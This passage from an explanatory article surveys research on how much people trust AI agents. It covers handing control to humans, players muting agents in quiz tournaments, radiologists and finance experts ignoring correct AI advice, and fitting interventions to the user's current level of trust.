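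When an agent stays silent, users also have to solve the problem alone, which is harder for people who know little about the subject. The agent can instead hand over to a person, but that person needs enough time and information to take charge. For self-driving cars, Wagner and colleagues recommended tools that detect when a driver isn't paying attention. Such a tool could keep a car from handing control to a sleeping driver, but the car would then need a safe way to stop by itself.

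In the quiz tournaments, the players decided when to mute an agent. Gor and colleagues estimate that the teams that benefited from muting gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 18% of the decisions to mute came too early, by almost ten questions on average, so the team lost the agent's later correct answers. The one team that didn't benefit from muting was strong and had muted its agents too readily.

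### When people should trust an agent more

Holbrook says in the UC Merced profile that almost all of the research is about getting people to trust robots more, although they may already trust them too much. But some people reject agents that would help them. In the finance experiment, when self-rated experts who always received advice had first answered wrongly, they accepted 57% of the AI's correct recommendations at the start but only 41% later. They received no feedback, so the decline can't have been a reaction to seeing the AI fail.

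Wolczynski and colleagues also cite two studies of radiologists. In one, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In the other, radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using the AI's input in their final judgements because they found it too demanding to assess.

The case for raising trust is strong if the agent is usually right when it disagrees with the user. If it is right in 80% of disagreements and the user accepts only 40% of its advice, the user is probably losing more correct answers by relying on the agent too little than they would by relying on it too much. If it is right in only 30% of disagreements, persuading the user to accept more advice would usually make the results worse, unless the user became much better at choosing which advice to accept.

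*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes matching the intervention to how much the user trusts the agent at the time, since people tend to reject correct advice when their trust is low and accept wrong advice when it is high. A compulsory pause might help a student who copies every answer from a chatbot, but it would give a radiologist who already ignores a good system another reason not to use it. The radiologist would probably benefit more from seeing how often the system was right in cases where they had disagreed with it.
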